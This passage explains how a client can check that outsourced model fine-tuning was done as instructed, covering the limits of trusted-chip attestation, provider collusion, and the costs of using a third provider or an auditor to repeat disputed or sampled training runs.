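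The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip before it reached the data centre, since any of them could have added a backdoor. Nawaz and colleagues also describe attacks on a working chip. An attacker running software on the same machine can sometimes infer secrets from how the protected program uses shared parts of the processor, though careful programming can prevent many of these leaks. Somebody with physical access can measure the chip's power consumption or tap the wires connecting it to other components, and software offers less protection against these attacks.

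Physical attacks matter here because the untrusted provider may own the machine. A small fine-tuning company that rents its GPUs from a large cloud company would need that company's help to carry out such an attack, so the client relies on the two not to collude. This may be more plausible than assuming that two small competitors won't collude, because a large cloud company has much more business to lose.

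The signed report shows which program ran but not whether the program is harmless. The client must inspect the training code or have someone it trusts do so.

### When to pay for a third provider or an auditor

A client can hire a third provider to settle disagreements by repeating only the disputed jobs. If 5% of jobs end in a disagreement, the client pays for an average of 2.05 runs per job instead of three. If a job is divided into sub-runs that are repeated separately, the third provider has to redo only the disputed sub-run. The client should sign a contract with the third provider in advance and not tell the other two who it is.

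To catch collusion, the client must also send the third provider some jobs on which the first two agree. If it does this for a random tenth of jobs, the average rises to about 2.15 runs per job, and the client has at most a 10% chance of catching collusion on any one job.

An auditor the client has good reason to trust is a better purchase than a second provider when the available providers share an owner, a cloud or a government that the client fears. The same is true when the data is too sensitive to give to a second provider, as long as the auditor can work on the client's premises.

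An auditor can also be cheaper. Having 16 servers repeat five of 45 sub-runs adds 167% to the training bill and catches single-step tampering 11% of the time. An auditor that repeats the whole run adds about 100% and, if the training is reproducible, catches any departure from the instructions. If the client trusts an auditor that much and the auditor has enough computers to repeat the whole run, the client could hire the auditor to do the training instead.
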